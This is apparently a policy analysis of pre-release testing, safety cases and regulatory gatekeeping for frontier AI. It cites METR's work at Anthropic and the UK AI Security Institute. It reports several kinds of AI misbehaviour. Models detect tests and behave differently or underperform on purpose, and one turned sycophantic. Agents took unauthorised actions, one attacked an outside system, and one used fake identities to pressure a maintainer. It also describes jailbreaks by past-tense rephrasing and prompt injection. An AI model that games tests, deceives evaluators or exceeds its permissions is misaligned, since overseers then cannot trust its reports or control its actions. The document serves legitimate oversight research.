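Bengio and colleagues report in the international review that reliable testing before release became harder in the year to February 2026, as models more often told tests apart from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. Some test errors make models look too capable, as when a model reaches the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Errors that hide a model's problems are worse when the test decides whether it can be released. One group of researchers trained language models to sound warmer, after which the models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical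 advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so an authority comparing the scores before and after would have missed the problem.

Safeguards are as sensitive to small changes as abilities are. Researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A tester who tried only the present tense would have recorded a refusal.

The results of red-teaming, in which a group plays the part of an attacker and searches for weaknesses, also depend on who is in the group, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model has tools. Two honest teams could examine the same model and disagree, and the review cites research that questions whether red-teaming gives reproducible results at all. If a law requires "testing" without specifying any of these conditions, a developer can comply with a weak test, even in good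 faith.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls for each test report to record the version of the system, its environment, the task, the method for drawing out abilities, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the result to a risk. The document grew out of a meeting of scientists, companies and government institutes in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann note that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so most tests tend to understate the danger. They cite an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The company's tests missed that the update had made the model excessively eager to agree with people, and it went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour.

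Testers can reduce this bias by examining a version of the model without refusals, giving it tools, or making small changes to its internal workings to see whether they bring out a hidden ability. These methods make testers more likely to detect the model's abilities, but they all require more access than a customer has.

The calculation above assumes that the model does not react to being tested. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, suggested otherwise. According to Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026), Anthropic described the model as "adept at distinguishing evaluations from real deployment" and not always forthright about it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, noticed that the model often remarked on being tested and concluded that the results could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was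 aligned (had the goals and values its developers intended).

Apollo was testing how the model tends to behave, and test awareness affects this kind of test most, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Tests of ability are more reliable, because a model would have to underperform deliberately to distort them. Models have done that too, though so far only in experiments. If a model does show a dangerous ability in a test, the finding stands whether or not the model detected the test. Test awareness therefore makes passes less informative by an unknown amount but leaves failures about as informative as before.

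The IDAIS signatories in Beijing presumably included deception in their red lines because a model that could consistently mislead its designers and regulators about the other red lines would make the evidence about those lines worthless.

Casper and Mindermann list some possible remedies, such as removing the cues that give a test away and watching for suspicious behaviour during the test. They write that it is unclear how reliably future systems will recognise a well-designed test. Monitoring can also catch unauthorised actions, which a tester could easily miss by recording only whether agents completed their tasks. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) recounts that on 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 such actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models in controlled cyber tests, none of which caused known harm.

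### A safety case for a model that can hack

In the *Science* paper, a safety case has to make falsifiable claims, and the developer has to identify hazards, describe mitigations and model possible outcomes to assess the risk. The following example, again with invented numbers, shows what that could involve for an imaginary model that finds and exploits software flaws better than most professionals.

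The developer first defines the scope of its case. It wants to offer one version of the model as an online service, keep the trained parameters to itself and let the model use a limited set of tools. A later version with free access to the internet would need a new case.

The developer should next list the hazards. A criminal could use the service to shut down a hospital. A thief could steal the parameters and run the model without safeguards. The model could attack an outside system that nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. The developer should also explain how it searched for hazards, because the case can't address a hazard that is missing from the list.

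For each hazard, the developer makes a claim that testing could prove false. "Our model is secure" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "A skilled team without an approved account cannot get the model to complete an attack on a hospital network within 500 hours of trying", which such a team would refute by succeeding in 400.

The evidence has to match the claim. For this claim, the developer could hire such a team and publish what it tried. The file should also include tests of the model's raw ability, but for this model they will only confirm that it can hack, so the case has to rest on the safeguards and on the security around the parameters. If the developer used another AI system to grade the tests, it should include evidence about the grader. Casper and Mindermann warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human staff may struggle to verify the result.

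Then the developer describes its mitigations and estimates the remaining risk. Suppose it expects 1,000 serious criminal attempts a year. Identity checks turn away 90% of them, which leaves 100. Filters on requests and answers stop 95% of those, which leaves 5, and monitoring stops 80% of the rest before any damage occurs. That leaves one successful attack a year. The government sets the limit, and if it allows only one such attack every ten years, the developer's case fails.

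An expert reviewer would probably question the multiplication first, because it assumes that each safeguard works as well against people who have beaten the previous one as against everyone else. An attacker who splits the work into innocent-looking pieces may get past both the filters and the monitoring. If everyone who beats the filters also beats the monitoring, five attacks succeed each year instead of one.

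Attackers can also try again. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the previous edition of the international review, reports several developers' figures for prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards. The success rate was falling, but attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. If the tries are independent, such a safeguard blocks about 93% of single attempts but fails at least once in fifty tries about 97% of the time. The developer's 95% therefore has to refer to whole campaigns by determined attackers, and evidence about single requests would not support it.

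IDAIS signatories in Venice wanted the safety case to stay open after release. They suggested automatic checks on whether its assumptions still hold, and a safe shutdown if someone runs the model in an environment the case does not cover. For sufficiently advanced systems, they also wanted the case to discuss the company itself, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. Incentives matter because a monitoring team that loses funding whenever it delays a launch will not stay effective for long.

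Companies already do some of this. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ran internal tests and could not rule out that new models might help someone make biological weapons. They released the models with tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. In effect they treated an inconclusive test as a reason for precautions, which is close to putting the burden of proof on themselves. But they also decided for themselves that the precautions were enough, and Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 review that no established mechanism exists for validating such a decision before release. Some companies' safety frameworks refer to safety cases. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, together with METR's published review of its section on automated research, comes fairly close to the exchange the scientists had in mind, although METR had no power to stop anything.

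### How much proof each text demands

The texts differ in how strong the evidence has to be. The Beijing statement lists three ways to show that a model will stay behind the red lines, "such as through rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", though people sometimes remember it for demanding mathematical proof. The list is open and its items are alternatives, so a developer with thorough tests and no proofs could claim to have done what the signatories asked, if the tests were convincing.

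| Text | What the developer has to show | Evidence named | Could good tests be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | The model will not cross red lines | Evaluations, quantitative guarantees or proofs | Yes, if convincing |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Its plans keep risks within acceptable limits | A safety case | No |
| Venice, September 2024 | The system will not cross red lines | A quantitative analysis that would convince scientists | No, above the early-warning thresholds |
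| Shanghai, July 2025, in summaries | Safety assurance | Evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring | Apparently |
| London, April 2026 | Not specified | Testing above cyber thresholds | Apparently |

A quantitative guarantee is a limit on how often something goes wrong. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its model gives dangerous help in fewer than one request in a million. It would need about three million test requests without a failure, because the number required is roughly three divided by the rate it wants to rule out. A company can run that many tests. But the result holds only for requests like those in the test, and attackers look for other kinds.

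A proof would cover every possible input, but someone would first have to express "does not help with a cyberattack" in mathematics. They would then have to reason about a network with billions or trillions of parameters whose workings researchers cannot reliably explain. Proofs about the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that limits which computers an agent can contact, are more realistic. Concordia AI reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has a project on verifying the code that AI agents write. This is useful, but it verifies only the code, not the agent that wrote it.

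By September 2024, the Venice signatories no longer accepted tests as sufficient for advanced systems. They wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They asked for a "high-confidence safety case", which they defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published shortly after the meeting by Noema's editor-in-chief, Gardels, gives a different version, in which the case has to show that the design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner".

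The two wordings would lead to different rules. An authority can express a low probability of harm as a number. Whether a developer's case "would convince the scientific community" depends on the scientists judging it, and they disagree deeply about the risks of AI, so a few prominent sceptics might be able to block any model. The Oxford formula, under which developers have to satisfy regulators, is easier to apply because a regulator can reach a decision even when experts are divided.

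The Shanghai demands look more like a list of activities. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises them as mandatory safety evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring before and after deployment, under the heading of safety assurance. According to a press account on NetEase, a Chinese news portal, frontier models must *pass* evaluations before deployment, including some by third parties. Passing an evaluation requires a standard, which merely carrying one out does not. However, a journalist's paraphrase is weak evidence that the signatories meant to set a standard.

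The London signatories dropped safety cases. In the text from Tsinghua AIR, they wanted testing and delayed release "where warranted", to leave time to evaluate and fix the risks. They did not say who has to show that a delay is warranted, or that it no longer is. They expected serious attacks within a year, so they may have thought a simpler demand could become law sooner.

### Whether anyone could meet the standard

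Perhaps no developer of a frontier model could meet Venice's demand. Casper and Mindermann write that established evaluation methods cannot provide high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. All four founders of the dialogues are on their document's steering committee, so the objection does not come from outsiders. According to the 2026 international review, systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The Venice signatories themselves wrote that "we have not yet developed the necessary science".

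A critic can fairly conclude that the demand amounts to a ban. If a government required a high-confidence safety case tomorrow, no new frontier model could pass, and calling the rule a test would hide from voters and legislators that they were choosing a ban.

In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that safety cases are politically viable even among people who disagree about how far AI will advance, because it is easier to show that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited. People who expect very powerful AI should want the requirement in place, and people who expect AI to stay limited can also support it because they should expect developers to meet it easily.

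This reply is politically clever, and it is true for weaker models. If a model cannot write a working attack program even when experts push it hard, its developer can argue that the hazard does not arise, and the case on cyberattacks might take a few pages. The reply helps little with the frontier models of 2026, because several developers report that their tests no longer rule out a "high" level of risk in cybersecurity or biology. Those developers can't argue that their models lack the ability, so they have to show that their safeguards hold, and the London signatories called those safeguards "far from adequate".

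The red lines may make this harder. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks concerns what an AI system is *able* to do on its own, regardless of who has access to it. If "system" means the model together with its filters and identity checks, good safeguards keep it from crossing the line. If it means the model alone, the hypothetical hacking model has already crossed the line, and no safety case can change that. The signatories did not settle which meaning applies, so a law would have to.

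The *Science* paper's own standard is milder than Venice's. Developers would have to keep risks within "acceptable limits" set by governments. A government could choose a limit that today's best developers can just about meet, and tighten it as methods improve. Some companies already measure the risk of a new model by how much it adds to the risk from existing ones. That is much easier to show than absolute safety, but the baseline changes with each release. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the existing risk, the total rises to about 2.6 times its starting level, even though each increase looks small.

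Narrowing the conditions of release is a better way out, because a safety case only ever covers a stated context.

A developer that cannot show its hacking model is safe for the public might still show that it is safe for 200 vetted security teams to use in repairing their own systems. The London signatories recommended this kind of early access for defenders. Under such a rule, a model that did not meet the standard for general release would be delayed or withheld from the public, but vetted defenders could still use it.

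Developers of open-weight models can't take this route. Once the parameters are public, the context includes everything that anyone might do with them, and users can remove the model's refusals. These developers can only argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability and that nobody could easily add it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data partly supports that argument, but the London signatories do not regard it as a durable solution by itself. For the most capable open-weight models, a strict burden of proof could well be a ban in practice.

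Some of the scientists would probably accept that consequence, and not only for open-weight models. Russell's "Full stop" remark of 2023 implies that a halt would mean the rule was working. Bengio and colleagues write in the *Science* paper that, without enough progress on safety, only extreme measures would stop competing companies from cutting corners. They see the fact that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case mainly as a reason to spend more on safety research, and they want it to get at least a third of AI research budgets.

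The rule could also fail in the opposite way if an authority unwilling to stop every frontier model starts to accept weak cases, and developers learn which phrases get a document approved. A certificate of safety would then rest on little more than the old tests. Whether a strict standard becomes a ban or a formality depends largely on how much confidence the authority requires, and none of the texts gives a figure.

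## Who would judge the evidence

Because there is no agreed level of confidence, much depends on who judges the developer's evidence. None of the scientists' documents quite describes a government testing institute that examines each new model and approves or blocks its release, though some come closer than others.

### How the documents divide the work

The signatories in Oxford left the final decision to regulators but expected others to do most of the examining. Under the IDAIS text, independent third parties would audit a frontier developer's information security and the safety of its models. The developer would also give the authorities its risk assessments, risk-management policies and, more unusually, predictions of how its systems will behave in outside evaluations and after release.

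Those predictions would help a regulator that can't run the tests. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will complete 10% of an auditor's hacking tasks, and the model completes 40%. Even if 40% is below the danger level, the regulator has learnt that the developer doesn't understand its own model very well, and can read the rest of the file with that in mind. "Gatekeeper" is a fair description of the Oxford regulator, though the signatories never asked it to test anything.

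Bengio and colleagues give governments the largest role. Developers write the safety case, while governments set the risk thresholds, codify best practice, and employ experts and outside auditors to assess the cases and conduct independent evaluations. The paper's wording could also mean that officials run the evaluations themselves, which would affect staffing but have little effect on authority.

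The authors doubt that states can quickly build the expertise to test models, and a government without it may also miss what a 300-page safety case leaves out. They seem to answer that checking an argument takes less skill than producing one, and that states can hire people who know how to check. Even so, they write that the new institutions will need far more money and talent than almost any existing policy plan would give them. Their plan still includes state evaluators who, with the power to license, would act as gatekeepers for exceptionally capable future systems.

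The IDAIS signatories in Venice spread the work most widely, among developers, domestic authorities, third-party auditors and, if a state so chooses, independent experts who approve the safety case. They also suggested giving engineers an individual duty to protect the public interest, like the one doctors and lawyers have, which would in effect make some of the company's own staff judges of the evidence. They asked states to fund their AI safety institutes properly but gave the institutes no part in approving models. They did not say what should happen if the experts are satisfied with a safety case but the authority is not.

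The London signatories came closest to describing state evaluators. They want leading AI jurisdictions to build domestic capacity to evaluate frontier systems for cyberattack capabilities and for how much they could help with biological misuse. In the text from Tsinghua AIR, however, authorities get early access to models only in the biology part, while the cyber part gives it to "validated defenders". The signatories therefore propose state evaluators for biology but give them no power to refuse a release. For cyber, they propose testing and delayed release but don't specify who would run the tests.

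In Beijing the signatories named nobody who had to be convinced, and in the summaries of the Shanghai statement the government only receives disclosures.

| Text | Developer | Outside auditors and experts | State | Are state evaluators the gatekeepers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Demonstrates that red lines will hold | Audit security and model safety | Regulators decide whether they are satisfied | Partly: the state decides, on other people's tests |
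| *Science* paper | Writes the safety case | Assess cases and evaluate models for governments | Sets thresholds and prepares to license | Yes, for exceptionally capable future systems |
| Venice | Writes the safety case | Auditors verify claims; experts could approve the case | Mandates testing and audits | Hardly: experts approve, if a state requires it |
| London | Helps set cyber thresholds | Defenders use models early to repair flaws | Builds its own capacity to evaluate | Evaluators, yes; gatekeepers only by inference |

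### Approval by independent experts

Venice's expert approval would need rules that the signatories did not set, including how many experts must agree. Suppose a panel of seven reads each safety case. Each member has a 10% chance of rejecting a sound case and a 60% chance of noticing the flaw in an unsound one, and they err independently. If approval must be unanimous, the panel stops 99.8% of the unsound cases but also 52% of the sound ones. If four votes are enough for approval, it stops only about 0.3% of the sound cases, but only 71% of the unsound ones.

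So the voting rule alone could make the gate nearly impossible or fairly easy to pass, even with the same people and evidence. In practice, experts who trained in the same few laboratories will tend to make the same mistakes. This brings the verdict under either rule closer to what a single expert would decide, and if all seven always agreed, the panel would be no better than one expert.

Finding independent people may be harder than choosing a rule. The *Science* paper's acknowledgements list company ties for several of its authors, who are the sort of scientists a government would invite. Jeff Clune was a senior research adviser to Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined that company after the manuscript was written. Three others had founded or were running their own firms. These ties are not improper, but a state that excluded everyone who had them would lose many of the people best able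 to assess the evidence. If it included them, it would need rules on disclosure and on when experts must sit out a decision. It would also have to decide who pays the panel, since experts paid by the developer have a reason to want to be invited back.

### The access a judge needs

Most customers use a frontier model through a website or an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Bengio and colleagues say regulators can and should require much more access for external auditors, namely on-site, "white-box" and fine-tuning access from the start of a model's development.

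With white-box access, an auditor can inspect the model's parameters and the intermediate calculations behind each answer. This could help with models that can detect when they are being tested. If the auditor can find the internal activity associated with detecting a test, they can suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Suppose a model refuses to answer any of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. An auditor who can only send prompts can report only that the model refused the ones they tried. If the auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, they can remove the refusals and might find that it answers 5 of the questions correctly, or 70. Someone who stole the parameters could do the same, so a government would want much tighter security around a model that answered 70 than around one that answered 5.

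On-site access lets auditors do this work on the company's own machines, so the parameters never leave the building. It also lets them talk to employees. The Venice signatories wanted auditors to have enough access to "staff, systems and records" to verify the developer's claims. Such access might reveal an unfavourable test that the developer ran but left out of its file.

Auditors who start early have more time to test a model. Bengio and colleagues thought governments should do more than make companies report "voluntary or underspecified" evaluations shortly before deployment. An auditor who arrives a week before the launch can't do much fine-tuning, and company staff will want the audit finished.

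The objections to deep access mostly concern theft and precedent. Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper, accepts that some evaluations need more than API access but asks for a clear justification each time. It warns that if Britain seeks too much access, other countries may demand the same, compromising companies' commercial secrets. Working on site eases some of the worry about theft but doesn't address the precedent.

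Evaluators' access has improved in practice, though it depends on the company. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

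These arrangements were voluntary. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists the "lack of statutory powers for model access" as a gap. If a company refused access to a British evaluator, the evaluator would have little recourse.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's later assessment of Anthropic shows how much access a company can give voluntarily and where it can end that access. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training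 compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

Its main finding, which applies to well-specified tasks, is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The finding is based on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would be nearly ten of the extra twelve months if Anthropic made two years of progress in one.

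A judge would have to pay more attention to the interval than to the headline figure. Anthropic's own threshold, a doubling, lies well inside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so neither a developer nor a government could prove its side from this measurement alone. Even after eleven weeks of competent outside work, the decision would depend on who had the burden of proof.

Outsiders can't check how METR reached its figures, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the public version lacks key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,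 so publishing it might not have resolved many questions.

Anthropic probably redacted so much more than the companies in the spring pilot because of the subject matter. A competitor could learn a lot from evidence about what makes research go faster, but little from hearing that an agent misbehaved in a test.

Anthropic also narrowed the assessment midway through by dropping a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question. An inspector with a legal right to the records could have continued the check.

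METR disclosed some pressures on its own judgment, too. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR has been blunt despite that dependence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and decided that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

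In its review of the August edition, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, though it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer can think a model is probably safe and still reject the argument for its safety. If the developer carried the burden of proof, a finding like the one in May would be enough to hold up a release, whatever the reviewers believed about the model, but METR's finding had no such legal effect.

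In late November, the Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted version. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something does not justify refusing to share it with a committee in confidence.

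Byrne's point seems right, at least for a regulator, because a licensing authority could hardly do its job if it saw only what the public sees. Anthropic may have good reasons to trust a few researchers more than a committee of politicians, but it had already shown the material to one outside body in confidence, so it does not seem to object to confidential disclosure in principle.

An authority would also need to be able to return and check whether a company had fixed the problems it found. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but that METR has not verified this.

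### Whether governments have the people

The *Science* paper raised doubts about state expertise in May 2024, and Britain has since tested them more seriously than most countries. Its institute opened in November 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that it had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026. The Tony Blair Institute put the government's commitment to it in 2024 at £400 million to the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to strengthen existing regulators. The government's institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and a year later it was running simulated company networks for OpenAI's newest models to attack.

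That is quick for a government. On testing models for particular dangers, the doubt now looks too pessimistic, at least for one country.

Judging every release would be a much bigger job. METR's assessment of one question at one company took 2.5 people about 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. If a complete safety case contained ten claims that were equally hard to check, a review would take 275 person-weeks. A hundred specialists who each worked 46 weeks a year could complete about 17 such reviews annually. Three companies that each released a model every two months would need 18. Ten claims is a guess, and reviewers could reuse some of their work when a new model resembled the last one. But this estimate leaves them no time for the research that keeps their tests up to date.

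An official tester that wants companies to contain their models must also be able to contain them when it runs dangerous tests. Anthropic says that during one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny.

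The British institute's legal position has developed more slowly than its expertise. Its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and the website that carries the letter describes the institute as a research organisation within a government department. The Tony Blair Institute had recommended making the AI Security Institute an independent body by law. It cited Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning, because the centre was supposed to become independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute thought this had made it less effective.

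The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024, and took its present name in June 2025. It was set up to work with developers through voluntary agreements and is not a regulator. It can test open-weight models without anyone's agreement, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of several from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An open-weight release gives every evaluator the white-box and fine-tuning access that the scientists want, but by then testing can no longer prevent the release.

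China has a network instead of a single institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the second dialogue. Because these organisations have their own staff and budgets, comparing the association's size with that of the British institute would not mean much. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, rather than the association, has the power to keep a public chatbot off the Chinese market.

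### Whether the body that tests should be able to refuse

The Tony Blair Institute made the fullest argument for keeping the two jobs apart in its position paper, written while the British government was drafting a bill on frontier AI. One of the paper's six authors, Robert Trager, co-directs the Oxford initiative that later helped organise the London dialogue. Contributors included staff of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, although neither they nor the authors necessarily agreed with every point.

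The authors wanted Parliament to make the British institute independent but wrote that it "should not become a regulator", because companies cooperate with it as a trusted technical body and regulating them would undermine that trust. The argument has some force, since an engineer will probably talk more freely about a model's odd behaviour to a researcher than to an official who can block the launch.

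In their plan, the institute would develop methods and standards, monitor whether companies comply, and report the results publicly. Companies would run most evaluations themselves, perhaps with help from private assurance firms. Existing regulators would handle enforcement, possibly joined for a while by ministers acting on the institute's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse. They compared the institute's role to that of the National Data Guardian, which issues guidance on health data and leaves the regulatory powers to the Information Commissioner's Office. They thought a new regulator might eventually be necessary and would take several years to set up.

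Separation could also help expose mistakes, because a body that has approved a model has an interest in having been right and may be slow to find fault with it later. The United States certifies aircraft through one agency and investigates crashes through another for much the same reason.

Bengio and colleagues lean toward having the same body judge the evidence and act on it. They want national institutions with both "strong technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly". If these were separate, a tester who found a few days before a model's release that it could take over a power company's network would have to persuade a second body, which may not have anyone who understands the test. A short memo could easily leave out the details that make the result convincing.

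The argument from trust also has a weakness. If companies are open with an evaluator because it can't refuse them anything, they can also redact its findings or drop a line of inquiry, as Anthropic did with METR. A legal right of access would protect the evidence better than good relations do. Good relations still matter, especially for a country that builds few frontier models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, and that it treads "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

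Part of the 2024 case is now out of date. It was based on the view that the frontier systems of the time posed limited cyber and biological risks, and it found no clear need for a new regulator in the near future. By October 2026, Narayan was telling Parliament that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks, and announcing a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A month later, the Commons committee included the "power to stop" in its list of gaps. These developments weaken the argument for waiting, but not the argument for keeping the tester separate from the regulator, which did not depend on the risks being small.

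Medicines regulation suggests that the line could instead fall between producing the evidence and judging it. In the United States, drug companies run the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration's own scientists review the data before the agency approves or refuses the drug. The *Science* paper proposes a similar scheme but also calls for independent evaluations of the models.

A government could also keep the testers in their current institution and give them a legal right of access, along with the power to pause a release for a few weeks while a separate regulator decides. The engineers would then have some reason to be guarded with the testers, but less than if the testers could block the model permanently. The British institute would need new legislation for either power.

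## What legal powers the gate needs

For the gate to work, an authority needs access and the power to impose a short pause, but it must also be able to refuse or limit a release, withdraw a model already on sale, and punish a developer that ignores its decisions. Legislators then have to settle how quickly the authority must decide, how sure it must be, and who can overrule it. The scientists' documents cover most of these powers, at least in outline, but contain very little about procedure.

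### The powers and the rules for using them

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that can break into company networks. The authority first has to find out that the model can do this. A power to compel information lets officials demand test results, including unfavourable ones, and a power to compel access lets them or their auditors test the model themselves. Both powers need a penalty for refusal, because a company with a damaging result may otherwise benefit from withholding it.

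The authority also has to keep the model off the market while it decides. A licence does this by making the release on 1 March unlawful unless officials have approved it. Under a veto, the release is lawful unless officials have blocked it, so it can go ahead if the authority has too few staff to act by that date.

An authority that can only approve or reject models will probably approve some doubtful ones, because rejecting a model means writing off a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. With the power to attach conditions, it could limit such a model to vetted security teams, cut it off from the open internet and require monthly reports on misuse.

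Some approvals will be mistakes, so the authority also needs the power to suspend or recall a model after release. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but nobody can recall published parameters.

Penalties have to be large enough to deter violations. If releasing a month early is worth $300 million and officials catch three offenders in four, a developer that cares only about money will break the rule unless the fine exceeds $400 million.

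Deadlines protect developers from an authority that never decides, but a legislature also has to choose what happens when officials miss them. American law offers two precedents. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, even if the agency is late. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and wait, usually thirty days, and may then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law resembles the merger rule. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, evaluation would be mandatory, but the government could not block a model, and developers could release it once a deadline had passed.

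The standard of proof determines how sure the authority has to be. If officials put the chance that a model has some dangerous ability at 5%, the model could be released under a rule that requires them to show that danger is more likely than not, but not under a rule that requires the developer to show that the chance is below 1%.

A right to appeal protects a developer from a mistaken or vindictive refusal. But if a court lets a company publish a model's parameters during the appeal, the government could win the case and still be unable to undo the release. Keeping the refusal in force until the court rules would avoid this, provided that the court rules within weeks.

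| Power or rule | What the scientists ask for | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Compel information and access | Registration (Oxford, Beijing); deep access for auditors (*Science*, Venice); early access in biology (London) | Penalties for refusing |
| Forbid release until a decision | Demonstration to regulators (Oxford); readiness to license (*Science*); optional expert approval (Venice); delay (London) | What happens if nobody decides |
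| Attach conditions | Access controls, information security and limits on autonomy (*Science*) | Who can change the conditions |
| Suspend or recall | Shutdown of systems that cross red lines, with all copies (Oxford); "levers" (Beijing); a halt to deployment (*Science*) | Who gives the order |
| Punish | Liability for foreseeable harm and for false safety claims (*Science*) | Fines and loss of permission |
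| Decision deadline | Nothing | Everything |
| Standard of proof | "Regulators' satisfaction" (Oxford); "acceptable limits" (*Science*); high confidence (Venice) | Any figure |
| Appeal | Nothing | Everything |

Scientists understandably left appeals out of a statement of a page or two. American senators had a fuller list of powers at about the time of the Oxford meeting. The 2023 framework from Blumenthal's office proposed that an independent oversight body grant licences on condition that developers maintained programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could also audit applicants and work with other enforcers.

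### Beijing's levers and London's compact

The Beijing signatories wanted registration to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Officials might stem distribution by ordering a website that hosts models to take one down. They might stem operation by ordering the developer to close its service, or a data centre to stop running the model for a customer. Officials would know from the registration whom to order, but a legislature would have to create each of these powers separately.

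The signatories may have had in mind a register from which the state could remove a model. If running an unregistered model were illegal, removal would work as a ban, and registration would in effect be a licence. The sentence can be read this way, but it does not have to be. Either way, officials might persuade the main hosting sites to delete an open-weight model, but they could not find every copy on private computers.

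London's phrase, "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", raises a different problem, because "compact" has no settled meaning in this setting. It could mean a contract between a government and the leading developers, which would let the government sue a company that released a model too early. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so a new or foreign company could ignore the thresholds. A statute would bind everyone in the country, but getting one through a legislature would be slower and less predictable.

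The signatories wanted governments and developers to set the cyber thresholds jointly. A contract is the most natural way to do this, though a statute could also make negotiated thresholds binding. With either, developers could hold out for a high threshold. A legislature could reduce that problem by letting the authority set the threshold itself if talks produced none within, say, six months.

The case for some kind of law is that a developer can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient, and a company that delays a model on its own may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A binding rule delays them both. The word "alone" suggests that the signatories expected voluntary commitments to continue alongside binding rules.

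### The laws in force

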